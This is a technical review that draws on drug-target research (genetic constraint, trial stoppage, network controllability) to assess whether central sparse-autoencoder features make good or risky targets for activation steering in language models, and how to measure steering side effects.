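Minikel, Karczewski and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating drug targets through human loss-of-function genetic variation*, calculated constraint scores for 17,604 genes from the DNA of about 126,000 people. A lower score means more constraint. The targets of approved drugs averaged 44 per cent and all genes averaged 52 per cent, so drug targets were slightly more constrained. The researchers warn against concluding that constrained genes make better targets, because membership of druggable gene families, links to disease and activity in particular tissues all affect the averages.

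Of the 383 targets, 73 scored below 12.8 per cent, the average for genes in which losing one copy causes severe disease. Drugs that reduce the protein's activity act on 52 of these 73, including the targets of statins and aspirin, which millions of people take for years. An essential gene can therefore still be a good target for an inhibitor. However, the study did not compare side effects, so it doesn't show that such drugs are as safe as others.

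A low score can also reflect a disadvantage too small for a doctor to notice. The gene HTT, which causes Huntington's disease when it carries a particular mutation, is highly constrained. Yet Minikel and colleagues argue that enough people have one disabled copy that someone would have noticed if the loss caused an obvious illness. *Unbiased human genomic characterization of polyglutamine disorder genes to guide biological understanding* (2025), which covers the group of diseases that includes Huntington's, counts high constraint as an unfavourable feature in a drug target. For HTT, high constraint seems to be a reasonable warning but not a reason to reject the target.

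### Why clinical trials stopped

Stopped trials provide evidence about drugs that a study of approved drugs would miss. Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, trained a language model to classify the reasons researchers gave for stopping 28,561 trials early. The most common reason was a shortage of participants. Only 977 trials stopped because of safety or side effects.

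Trials were 1.5 times as likely to stop for safety reasons if the drug's target was among the most constrained genes, and 1.3 times as likely if the target was active in many tissues. They were less likely than expected to stop for these reasons (an odds ratio of 0.8) if the target was active mainly in one or a few tissues. The risk was also higher if the target had ten or more binding partners.

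This supports premise 2, with two reservations. Cancer trials had a large influence on the results, and they were about twice as likely as other trials to stop for safety reasons. The link between constraint and safety appears within cancer trials, so mixing them with other trials doesn't fully explain it, but it may not hold for other diseases. The researchers also tested many properties without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the weaker associations could be due to chance.

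Genetic constraint, breadth of tissue expression and number of protein interactions are also hard to separate. A gene that is active in every tissue is more likely to be important in at least one of them, and its protein has more opportunities to bind others. The analysis considered these properties one at a time, so it can't show whether a well-connected target is risky because of its connections or because the drug reaches it in every organ.

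### Which functions a target has

Minikel and Nelson tested whether targets with more functions cause more side effects, which would be a natural explanation for premise 2. For each drug, they counted the traits genetically linked to its target and compared this with the number of side effects on the label. The correlation was −0.01. If the number of linked traits is a fair measure of how many functions a target has, drugs whose targets had more functions did not have more side effects.

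Poor data could hide a correlation, since drug labels include off-target effects and coincidences, and geneticists have studied some traits much more than others. But the same data did show that a side effect was twice as likely if the drug's target had a genetic link to a very similar trait. The pattern was especially clear for tachycardia, an abnormally fast heartbeat, which was a listed side effect of 31 of the 40 drugs whose targets had a genetic link to it.

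The specific functions of a drug target therefore predicted side effects better than the number of functions it had. If steering works the same way, a developer would learn more from testing which behaviours a feature is involved in than from counting its connections.

The 2026 study by Ferolito and colleagues also casts doubt on a simple link between essentiality and the number of side effects. It applied Mendelian randomisation to 16,915 genes and 1,449 traits. This method treats natural variants that raise or lower a gene's activity as a stand-in for a drug. For instance, if people who inherit lower activity of a gene have more liver disease, a drug that inhibits the gene's protein might damage the liver.

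They found no association between a gene's intolerance of loss of function and its number of predicted adverse effects. Intolerance of variants that alter a protein without necessarily disabling it had a statistically significant association with that number, but the correlation was only 0.04. Raising a gene's activity and lowering it each had a median of four predicted adverse effects. This last result is relevant to steering with a positive α, which removal experiments don't test.

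These are predictions of limited accuracy. The researchers grouped the adverse effects predicted for approved drugs into 380 gene-trait combinations, and found reports of 154 (41 per cent) in the US government's database of adverse events. The method may also work less well for the most constrained genes, because natural selection removes variants that greatly change their activity. The absence of a link with loss-of-function intolerance is therefore weaker evidence than if the researchers had counted the side effects of actual drugs.

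The evidence supports a weak form of premise 2. Drugs that act on essential proteins tend to have more side effects and somewhat more trouble in trials, but the tendency is too small and inconsistent to predict the outcome for a particular target. The evidence is weaker for degree than for essentiality.

### Central hits and network influence

Whether a central target is a good choice also depends on what the drug is meant to do. In a 2013 review of network methods in drug discovery, Csermely and colleagues proposed two strategies. For infections and cancers, where the aim is to kill the bacterium or tumour cell, they recommended attacking central nodes, which they called the central hit strategy. For other diseases, such as diabetes, the aim is to return the patient's own cells to a healthy state, so they recommended acting on the neighbours of central nodes to influence those nodes indirectly.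 They called this the network influence strategy.

A drug that acts on a central target is safest when the target is essential to the disease but not to the patient. Penicillin, for example, blocks enzymes that bacteria need to build their cell walls, and human cells have no cell walls. Tumour cells share most of their proteins with healthy cells, so cancer drugs often harm both, and patients accept side effects that would be unacceptable in a hay fever drug.

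Existing drugs roughly fit this division. In Hase and colleagues' network, targets of cancer drugs averaged 7.82 partners, compared with 4.24 for targets of other drugs. *A comparative study of disease genes and drug targets* (2015) found a similar contrast in a larger network, where cancer targets had an average degree of 48.3 and targets for metabolic diseases 18.6. The proteins that cause metabolic diseases were slightly better connected than the metabolic targets, with an average degree of 21.1. This might happen if drugs were acting near the disease proteins and not directly on the best-connected ones. But these figures describe the targets that companies chose and could reach with a molecule, so they don't show that either strategy produces better or safer drugs.

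Some researchers still favour central targets for cancer. Ashraf, Ong and colleagues (2018), in *A side-effect free method for identifying cancer drug targets*, propose ten well-connected proteins, partly because eigenvector centrality distinguished the targets of approved drugs from those of withdrawn drugs better than degree did. Betweenness did not distinguish them at all. Despite the paper's title, the researchers did not test whether drugs against the ten proteins cause side effects. Withdrawal is also an imperfect sign of side effects, because companies can withdraw a drug for being ineffective.

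Steering usually has the same aim as the network influence strategy. A developer who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests also wants it to go on writing, reasoning and answering harmless questions. Even a developer who wants to disable one ability completely has to preserve the others, which share a residual stream with it. A feature would be comparable to the bacterial cell wall as a target only if it served the unwanted behaviour and nothing else. Cancer drugs that hit hubs succeed by killing cells, but a steered model has to keep working, so the success of those drugs is a poor argument for steering central features.

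## Influence and control are different properties

A feature has influence if steering it changes a lot. It gives control over a behaviour if steering it reliably produces that behaviour without changing others. A central feature can affect many other features, but it may be unable to affect just one. A building's main power switch similarly affects every lamp but can't turn on only the one in the hall.

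### Driver nodes

In 2011, Liu, Slotine and Barabási asked how many nodes someone has to push to bring a whole network into any chosen state. They assumed that the nodes obey linear dynamics, which *Control hubs of complex networks and a polynomial-time identification algorithm* (2022) writes in the standard form (with other letters) as

dx/dt = Wx + Du

Here x lists the states of all the nodes, W holds the edge weights, u lists the outside signals and D records which nodes receive which signals. Driver nodes are the nodes that receive signals. Structural controllability theory requires only a list of which edges exist. This is useful because, as *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) points out, the weights in real networks are usually unknown or only partly known.

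*Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains how to find the smallest set of drivers. Choose as many edges as possible such that no two start at the same node or end at the same node. This is a maximum matching. A node counts as matched if one of the chosen edges points at it, and every unmatched node needs its own signal. With N nodes and M chosen edges, the number of drivers is

number of drivers = max(1, N − M)

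Suppose a regulator R acts on a hub H, and H acts on three targets, T1, T2 and T3. Only R and H have outgoing edges, so a matching can contain at most two edges, such as R→H and H→T1. That leaves R, T2 and T3 unmatched, so the network needs 5 − 2 = 3 drivers. The matching could use T2 or T3 instead of T1, so any two of the targets can be drivers alongside R. But every maximum matching contains R→H, so the hub is never a driver.

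The hub, H, has more influence than any node except R, which acts through it, but H moves its targets together. If the edge to T1 has weight 2 and the edge to T2 has weight 1, any signal to H that raises T1 by 2 also raises T2 by 1. Someone who wants to raise T1 alone has to push one of the targets directly.

Liu, Slotine and Barabási found that driver nodes tended not to be hubs in both real and simulated networks. One reason is that a node with many incoming edges has many chances to be matched. But the result depends on the direction of the edges. If R is deleted from the example, no other node can move H, so H becomes a driver in every solution. *Structural controllability of complex networks based on preferential matching* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2013) showed that many networks have several smallest driver sets, and that some of these sets consist of nodes with high or medium degree.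 In some networks, the drivers had a higher average degree than the network as a whole.

No edge in Kendiukhov's causal-effect graph of Geneformer points to a layer-5 feature, so matching would classify every layer-5 feature as a driver, whether it had 2,000 edges or two. Matching therefore gives little help in choosing features from that graph.

### Node dynamics, edge weights and energy

Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) objected that the number of drivers a network needs depends on the dynamics of its individual nodes, not on its degree distribution. In the example above, a target keeps its value until something pushes it, but most real quantities decay on their own, as a protein does when the cell breaks it down. The theory represents this decay as an edge from each node to itself. These self-edges form a matching that covers every node, so the formula gives a single driver. *Controlling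 edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) adds that this driver's signal may have to act on many nodes.

The extra control comes from timing. Suppose a push to H raises T1 and T2 by 1 each, and T1 fades twice as fast. By the time T2 has fallen to a half, T1 has fallen to a quarter. Pushing H a quarter as hard in the opposite direction then brings T1 to zero and leaves T2 at a quarter. Standard steering cannot use timing this way because it adds the same vector at every token. The developer can choose only the vector's strength, so they cannot set the two outputs independently.

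Edge weights can also change the number of drivers a network needs. Suppose two regulators both act on the same two targets. The matching contains two edges (M = 2), so two drivers should be enough. But if all four weights are equal, both regulators move the targets in the same proportion, and no combination of inputs to the regulators can control the targets independently. *Towards Optimal Robustness of Network Controllability* (2019) accounts for weights by replacing M with the rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent ways the nodes act on others. The rank here is 1, so the network needs three drivers.

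Exactly equal weights are rare, but nearly equal ones cause a practical problem. If one of the four weights is 1.01 and the others are 1, raising one target by 1 while leaving the other alone takes opposing pushes of about 100 on the two regulators. Sato (2025) warns in *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention* that a network can be controllable in theory but need too much energy to control in practice. In *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*, Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015) found that the energy depends strongly on the number of drivers, and that control is feasible if every node receives its own signal. In a language model, pushes as large as those in the example would probably ruin the text before they produced the wanted behaviour.

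Whether a hub is a good driver depends on the state someone wants to reach, and average energy can hide this. In *Persistent Homology Broadens the Controllable Subspace in Human Structural Connectomes*, Sale, Coraggio and colleagues (2026) modelled the wiring of 70 human brains and chose drivers either by the strength of their connections or by how many loops in the network they belonged to. The average energy differed by only about 0.2 per cent, but the well-connected drivers needed less energy to reach states involving association and sensorimotor areas, while those chosen by loops did better for the visual cortex.

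Steering also has a narrower aim than full controllability, which would mean being able to set every feature in a model. Sato's framework covers this case by counting only chosen target variables. A signal to H is enough if only T1 matters, but if T1 must rise while T2 stays the same, T2 must also be a target, and H alone is not enough. A developer who doesn't include the behaviours to be preserved among the targets will overestimate how much control a hub gives.

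### Control in human protein networks

Biologists have used the theory to classify proteins by how removing one changes the number of drivers. *Elucidating gene expression patterns across multiple biological contexts* defines a node as indispensable if its removal increases the number, dispensable if it reduces the number, and neutral if it leaves the number unchanged. The five-node example contains all three kinds.

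| Node removed | Drivers needed | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | |
| H | 4 | Indispensable |
| R | 3 | Neutral |
| T1, T2 or T3 | 2 | Dispensable |

The hub is never a driver, but it is indispensable because it carries a signal to one of its targets. If the hub were removed, that target would need its own signal.

In 2016, Vinayagam and colleagues applied this classification to a directed network of 6,339 human proteins. About 21 per cent were indispensable, and these were the main targets of disease-causing mutations, viruses and drugs. The result links a protein's position in the network to disease. But mutations and viruses do harm by disrupting the cell, which requires influence but not precision, so the result doesn't show that a drug acting on an indispensable protein gives precise control.

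Two other studies link control to biological importance. Devkota and Wuchty (2020), in *Controllability analysis of molecular pathways*, found that a minority of proteins control a large number of human pathways. Ishitsuka, Akutsu and Nacher (2016), in *Critical controllability in proteome-wide protein interaction network integrating transcriptome*, reported an association between a gene's role in controlling the network and whether losing that gene is lethal. Neither result shows that someone could change one pathway without disturbing the rest.

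Edge direction is a particular weakness in this work, because matching needs directed edges and many protein networks record only binding. In *Controllability Analysis of Intercellular Protein–Protein Interaction Networks*, Nozaki, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) choose the directions that minimise the number of drivers. This makes the calculation possible, but signals in the cell may not travel in those directions.

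A more modest use of the theory is to find indirect routes to a target. *In-silico personalized protein–protein interaction networks prioritize candidate compounds for glioblastoma* looks for proteins upstream of the ones a brain tumour needs, because often no drug acts directly on the needed proteins. This resembles the network influence strategy of Csermely and colleagues, although the aim here is to kill the tumour.

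### Input and output scores

In a language model, the text that activates a feature can be a poor guide to the effect of steering that feature. Arad and colleagues measured activation and steering effects separately. They first multiplied each feature's direction by the model's final matrix and kept the 20 tokens with the highest scores. These are the tokens the feature should promote if it acts directly on the output.

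The input score compares this list with the text that activates the feature:

input score = share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on its list

To compute the output score, the researchers steered the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how far the tokens on its list rose:

P = (1 − r / |V|) · p

output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

Here r is the rank of the list's highest-ranked token among all possible next tokens, p is that token's probability, and |V| is the vocabulary size. If steering raises that token from very unlikely to the model's first choice, with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8.

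A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B that fires on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from the word "primary". A feature for hair in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

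The pattern held across 6,800 features in two sizes of Gemma 2. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Centrality and control may therefore conflict, because the features with the highest output scores were mostly near the end of the model, where a feature has few later features to act on and so will have a low out-degree in a directed graph.

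Selecting features by output score improved steering. Without selection, generated texts averaged 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the steered feature's list. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, and discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular, because both the output score and the measure of success count tokens from the same list.

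AxBench, a set of steering tests, is more independent because it also grades whether the text is fluent and follows the user's instructions. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement on it over scores from an earlier study. The gain over their own unselected features was smaller, with the score rising from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, a factor of 1.9, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, a factor of 1.2. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead of steering scored about 1.07 at both layers.

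A high output score doesn't guarantee precision, either. Features with high scores of both kinds often promoted words that commonly appear beside the intended one. For example, steering a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. The score also provides little information about broad behaviours that no short list of tokens can represent, such as politeness or careful reasoning.

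### Labels that fail at other doses

Developers usually choose a feature by its label and check the label by steering the feature at one dose. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that this test is too narrow. Their steering grid varies the dose and steers one feature, several features together, or a random direction.

In the small model Qwen3-1.7B, researchers tested a feature whose label described disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and collected 96 answers at each steering dose.

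| Dose | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

If the label described the feature's effect, positive steering should have kept disclaimers common. At +500, the model instead began to describe itself as deep in contemplation, but only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering.

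The effect was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B, where a negative dose of a similar feature reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97 to 61 per cent and raised the share in which the model spoke as "we" from 6 to 100 per cent. Almost 89 per cent of these answers were free of heavy repetition. A screen of the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen found no further coherent switch, though many of the doses that changed the model's style also damaged its text, so it is unclear how common such switches are.

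Steering one feature at a time can also miss effects that several have together. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features, labelled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder, left recipes and car instructions intact at a dose of −500. When the researchers suppressed all three, some recipes kept their layout but had meaningless codes instead of content. This happened in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they pushed in random directions that distorted the stream by about the same amount.

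The researchers also tried five sets of three unrelated features. None produced the same failure, as none of the 360 texts contained the codes. But depending on the set, between 8 and 54 per cent of the texts broke down in other ways, compared with 4 per cent for the original three features. The choice of features determined the kind of damage more clearly than the amount.

### Features without a stable effect

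Even when a label is accurate, a feature's effect can vary with the prompt. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablated the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed each time. They then calculated

consistency = average of cos(Δₐ, Δ_b) over all pairs of contexts a and b

where Δₐ is the list of changes in context a. A consistency near 1 means that ablating the feature always shifts the scores in the same direction.

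The researchers studied two groups of features in Gemma 2 2B, using three types of SAE. The first group helps recall facts, such as which country a city is in. The second helps with operations on the prompt, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. Of 10,632 fact features with enough data, only 25 had effects that lay mainly along one direction. About 19 per cent had effects confined to a few dimensions, and most of the rest had no clear pattern. Only 3 of the 239 results for prompt operations showed effects mainly along one direction.

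The prompt features can still have great influence. In one task, the model had to find a pair of trigger words among distractors and give the label that the prompt had assigned to them. Ablating nine prompt features together reduced accuracy from 100 to 18 per cent, whereas ablating nine equally active features chosen at random left it at about 94 per cent on average. Yet none of the nine prompt features consistently pushed the output in one direction. This makes sense if they help the model copy whatever the prompt specifies, since copying "apple" and copying "car" require raising the probabilities of different tokens, and a fixed push towards particular tokens cannot do that.

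Low consistency does not always rule out steering. Suppose a feature changes the scores of three tokens by (1, 3, 0) in one context and (1, 0, 3) in another. The cosine between these changes is only 0.1, but the first token rises by 1 both times. A developer interested only in that token could raise its score reliably, though the effects on the other two would be unpredictable. The experiments removed features that were already active, so they don't directly show the effect of adding a feature where it was absent.

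### The control-window law

Some single neurons do give strong control over a behaviour. Hongliang Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, studied when this happens by adding a multiple t of a neuron's output direction v to the stream vector r. Later layers normalise the stream before reading it, so what matters is how far the push turns the vector, and its length has little effect. If v starts at right angles to r, as it nearly always did, the alignment between the new vector and v is

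cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

g = t / B, where B = |r| / |v|

Liu calls B the coherence budget, which is the dose at which the push is as large as the stream vector. If r has length 100 and v has length 2, then B = 50. A dose of 25 gives an alignment of 0.45, and a dose of 50 gives 0.71. Measurements in six models matched the formula to two decimal places.

The control-window law compares two alignments. The trigger is the alignment at which the behaviour appears, and the ceiling is the one at which the text collapses into repetition or nonsense:

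coherent control is possible if and only if trigger < ceiling

Comparing neurons at a fixed dose can therefore be misleading. In most of the models tested, text collapsed at around 1.5 times the budget. A dose of 100 is twice the budget of a neuron with B = 50, enough to ruin the text, but only a fifth of the budget of a neuron with B = 500, where it may have no effect. Either neuron might give good control at a suitable dose.

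One neuron in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B switches the model's answers from English to Chinese. Its trigger is 0.32 and its ceiling is 0.84, so it works at doses from about 0.34 to 1.55 times the budget. The switch occurred on all 12 prompts, even when the prompt told the model to answer only in English. Ten random neurons from the same layer, with similar budgets, never caused it. Within the working range, the first token was already Chinese, but near the lower edge the switch could take up to 96 tokens to appear.

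Steering a neuron in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B makes the model multiply when it should add. The effect starts at an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4, and the ceiling is again 0.84. Steering the neuron worked even when examples in the prompt showed addition, while steering ten comparable random neurons left the model adding correctly. The change always took about eight tokens to appear, and stronger steering did not make it faster. When Liu stopped steering, the model mostly returned to addition, whereas the model that had switched to Chinese usually continued in Chinese. The text already written is the likely reason, since without steering the model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts when its answer began in Chinese.

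These neurons would be easy to miss in a search for influence. Such searches commonly use the gradient as a shortcut, which estimates how much a very small push changes the output. The gradient ranked the arithmetic neuron last among 61 neurons, and the language neuron was in the bottom few per cent of its own ranking. Liu's explanation is that each neuron pushes the stream in a direction that barely affects the next token directly, and that later layers turn a large enough push into a decision. A graph built from small or direct effects could therefore make both neurons look peripheral.

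Super weights have enormous influence but provide no control. Removing one makes the model collapse without steering it towards any particular behaviour. In Liu's measurements, a super weight accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the size of the residual stream vector at the first token, but only 3 to 12 per cent at the tokens the model was generating.

As Liu acknowledges, the law is close to a definition, because coherent control means that the behaviour appears before the text collapses. Its scientific value depends on predicting the two alignments in advance. For 15 neurons not used to develop the law, Liu predicted the ceiling with an average error of 0.14. But Liu's predictions of whether a window existed were right for only 11 of the 15, and always guessing "yes" would have been right for 10. The trigger still has to be measured by steering. In Gemma 3 4B, text collapsed at an alignment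 of only about 0.3, which leaves little or no room for control.

The language and arithmetic neurons also meet only part of the definition of control. They reliably produce the chosen behaviour, and Liu found that the model could still do the task at hand inside the window. But the main check for other changes was whether the text became repetitive, which would not reveal a change in, say, the model's honesty. Not every behaviour has a neuron like this, either. Liu looked for one that switches the output to a structured data format and found none.

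### Broad features as levers

The best evidence for broad targets comes from *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary SAEs often find features for particular words or punctuation marks. The researchers trained a new kind of SAE in which a fifth of the features had to stay similar from one token to the next. In a sentence about photosynthesis, such a feature might represent plant biology and stay active throughout, while an ordinary feature might fire only on the plural noun "plants".

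They steered 30 features and had another language model grade whether the text contained the intended concept and whether it was coherent. The broad features gave a better trade-off between the two than features from existing SAEs, and worked over a wider range of steering strengths. Ordinary features often did nothing at low strengths and made the model repeat the same token at high ones.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is because steering usually activates a feature at every token. A topic feature is normally active across a whole passage, so constant activation is natural for it. A feature for one word is normally active only briefly, and keeping it active makes the model repeat that word.

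This is a counterexample to the idea that narrow features are always safer to steer. But the comparison used different kinds of SAE, so some of the advantage may come from the training method rather than the breadth of the features. Coherent text can also contain unwanted changes that the graders were not looking for. And a broad feature is not necessarily a hub. A plant biology feature, for example, may stay active for a whole page but affect only a few later features, all about plants.

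## Kinds of side effect from steering and how to measure them

Steering a feature can cause side effects because the feature has several functions, because its direction overlaps with those of other features, or because the steering is too strong for the model to work normally. A feature's connections can explain only some of these effects. To find out whether central features are riskier targets, researchers therefore need to know the cause of each side effect as well as its size.

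### Several jobs, overlapping directions and oversized pushes

Drugs cause harm in three ways that are roughly similar to the side effects of steering. *The Missing Enzymes* (Maciag and Karamyan, 2025) traces the toxicity of new drugs to their intended activity, to activity at other proteins, or to the chemical itself.

An on-target side effect of steering comes through the intended feature, because later parts of the model use that feature for more than one purpose. Hoang and colleagues found likely examples in Gemma 2 2B. Of the nine features that helped the model match trigger words to labels, four were also among five that helped it copy words. Steering one of these four to change how the model copies words might therefore also change how it assigns labels.

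An off-target side effect comes from overlap between directions. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the collateral damage of changing an activation vector from h to h' as

collateral damage = average of (f · (h' − h))² over all other features f

Here each f is a direction of length one. For plain addition, h' − h = αd, so the collateral damage is α² times the average squared cosine between d and the other features. Suppose there are only two other features, whose cosines with d are 0.1 and 0.3. A dose of α = 10 moves the activations by 1 unit along the first and 3 units along the second, so the collateral damage is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5.

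Nobody can list all of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate the damage from a sample of ordinary activations, which gives more weight to directions the model uses strongly. In Qwen2.5-14B, the estimate had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy across six benchmarks. This doesn't prove that overlap caused the loss of accuracy, because a larger push increases the estimate by definition and also takes the activations further from their normal range.

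Later layers rarely or never receive activations outside the normal range during training, so they may process them badly whichever direction steering pushes. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that normal activations lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, and that a model loses capability as steering moves its activations away from that surface. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a direct measurement of how many activations leave the normal range, though not in a language model. When researchers used SAEs to erase concepts at a moderate strength, between 45 and 100 per cent of the changed activations had lengths outside that range, depending on the SAE. Weaker settings did not erase all the concepts.

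Centrality should mainly worsen on-target side effects, because a feature with many outgoing causal edges can disturb many computations even if its direction overlaps with no other. Overlap should be worse for a hub in a graph of cosine similarities, which may be a different feature from the causal hub. There is no clear reason why a well-connected feature should push activations out of range sooner than others, and it may do so less often if it needs a smaller dose to produce the intended effect.

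| Source of the side effect | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The feature has several jobs | Other features change only in later layers, and the side effect remains after the researcher removes the overlap from d |
| Its direction overlaps with others | Other features change in the steered layer itself, before any later layer has run, and removing the overlap reduces the side effect |
| The push is too large | The side effect appears abruptly above some dose, and random directions of the same length also cause it |

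A researcher can remove the overlap with another feature g by subtracting the part of d that lies along g, which gives d' = d − (d · g) g. This works for a few features at a time, but a model with more features than dimensions has no direction at right angles to all the other features. If g is closely related to the target, removing the overlap may also weaken the intended effect.

### Changes in predictions and later features

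The most general measure of a side effect is how much steering changes the model's predictions on text that has nothing to do with the target. The usual formula is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(y) · ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

P(y) is the probability of next token y without steering, Q(y) is its probability with steering, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. If there are two possible tokens and steering changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.04. If steering instead changes both probabilities to 0.5, it is 0.37. Duan measured average divergences of no more than 0.007 in GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B at a dose of 1, so the steering in that study was very mild.

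KL divergence doesn't separate harmful changes from harmless ones, or unintended changes from intended ones. Suppose the next word could be "king", "queen", "actor" or "actress", and a developer steers towards words for women. Probability should move from "king" to "queen" and from "actor" to "actress", but the royal words should keep the same total. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) formalises this by treating the distribution as a product:

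P(w, z) = P(w) · P(z)

In this example, w is the gender of the word and z is whether it is royal or theatrical. Steering should change P(w) but not P(z), the off-target distribution. A researcher can then calculate the KL divergence of P(z) alone. In one of the paper's examples, ordinary steering made the unrelated word "friend" more likely. However, most behaviours don't divide this neatly, and it would be hard to say which words belong to the off-target part of a refusal.

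Another measure counts the later features that steering disturbs:

count(τ) = average number of later features j with |Δuⱼ| > τ

Δuⱼ is the change in the activation of feature j, τ is a threshold, and the average runs over contexts. Duan used a threshold of 0.05 and a fixed panel of frequently active features one to four layers after the steered feature. This is the closest of these measures to out-degree in a causal-effect graph, so it tends to be high for hubs almost by definition. It measures how far a disturbance spreads but not whether the model's behaviour gets worse.

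Duan also divided the count by the average length of Δℓ, the vector of changes in all the token scores. This adjusts for the strength of the effect, but Δℓ includes unintended changes, so a feature that badly disrupts unrelated tokens has a larger denominator and can look cleaner. The ratio is also hard to compare between models. In the groups of features that Duan tested, steering disturbed about 12 to 15 panel features in GPT-2 small and about 15 in Gemma 2 2B, but the ratio was about nine times as high in GPT-2, mainly because the same dose changed Gemma's token scores by much more.

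Hoang and colleagues measured the consistency of a feature's effect by comparing every pair of contexts. Duan instead compared each context with the average:

consistency = average of cos(Δℓᵢ, mean Δℓ) over all contexts i

Duan's version has a slight upward bias because it compares each context's effect with a mean that includes that effect. If the effects in 256 contexts were equally large and at right angles to one another, the score would be 1/√256, or about 0.06, instead of zero. The groups of Gemma features that Duan tested in 256 contexts scored only 0.07 to 0.10. They scored 0.17 to 0.21 when Duan ignored the sign of each cosine, but this counts a feature as consistent even if it makes a word more likely in one context and less likely in another. Low consistency isn't harmful in itself, but it means that a clean result on a few prompts doesn't reliably predict the result on others.

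### Behaviour and capability tests

None of these measures shows whether a steered model has become less honest or worse at arithmetic. For that, a researcher has to test behaviours and capabilities directly. Behaviour tests cover what the model tends to do, such as refusing harmless requests or relying on stereotypes. Capability tests cover what it can do, such as answering exam questions. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, put both kinds of score on one scale:

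degradation = (score without steering − score with steering) / range of the score

A fall in exam accuracy from 70 to 60 per cent is a degradation of 0.1, and so is a fall in fluency from 1.9 to 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 2. The sign is reversed for scores where lower is better, such as the rate of false refusals, so a negative value means that steering improved the score.

### Equal intended effect

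Comparing side effects at equal dose can wrongly make a hub feature look worse than a non-hub feature. Suppose a given dose of hub feature A moves the target behaviour by 2 units and disturbs 10 later features, while the same dose of non-hub feature B moves it by 0.5 units and disturbs 5. A disturbs twice as many features in total, but only 10 / 2 = 5 per unit of intended effect, compared with 5 / 0.5 = 10 for B.

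Dividing is only a shortcut, because side effects may not grow in proportion to the dose. If a dose changes 20 features by 0.04 each, none of them passes a threshold of 0.05. Doubling the dose changes each by about 0.08, and the count jumps from 0 to 20. It is safer to raise B's dose until it also moves the target by 2, or lower A's until it moves the target by 0.5, and then count again. If the text collapses before B moves the target by 2, the researcher should report the failure, because leaving out such cases would limit the comparison to peripheral features that steer well.

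### Controls

Any large enough push will disturb a model, so researchers need to compare steering with each feature to steering with random vectors of the same length. Yang and colleagues instead made a random control by shuffling the labels on the examples from which they calculated a steering vector. Shuffling removes the concept but keeps the same kind of text. The difference between two randomly chosen groups is usually much smaller than the difference between groups that differ in the concept, so researchers should rescale this control to the length of the original steering vector.

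Even a random direction of the right length may be too weak a control, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction may mostly miss the ones the model relies on. Hoang and colleagues therefore compared their chosen features with sets of other features that fired about as often and as strongly, drawing 20 such sets for each comparison. For a study of hubs, the best control would be a peripheral feature that fires about as often and as strongly as the hub.

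In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) reproduced basic feature steering in Llama 3.1 8B, but found that the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. Testing for side effects at one strength and on one set of prompts is therefore not enough.

The test prompts must also be ones where the side effect can appear. If steering makes a model agree with whatever the user claims, the change won't show on prompts where the user is right. A model that is already guessing on a four-option exam can't score much worse. Yang and colleagues suspect that such floor effects hid some of the damage in the smaller of their two models.

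Testing many side effects at once makes false positives more likely. With eleven independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43 per cent. Holm's correction keeps this chance below 5 per cent, partly by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 / 11 = 0.0045. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. One of Duan's results, with a p-value of 0.02, remained significant under Benjamini-Hochberg but not under Holm. Because these corrections also make it more likely that a real side effect will be missed, a non-significant result doesn't show that steering is safe.

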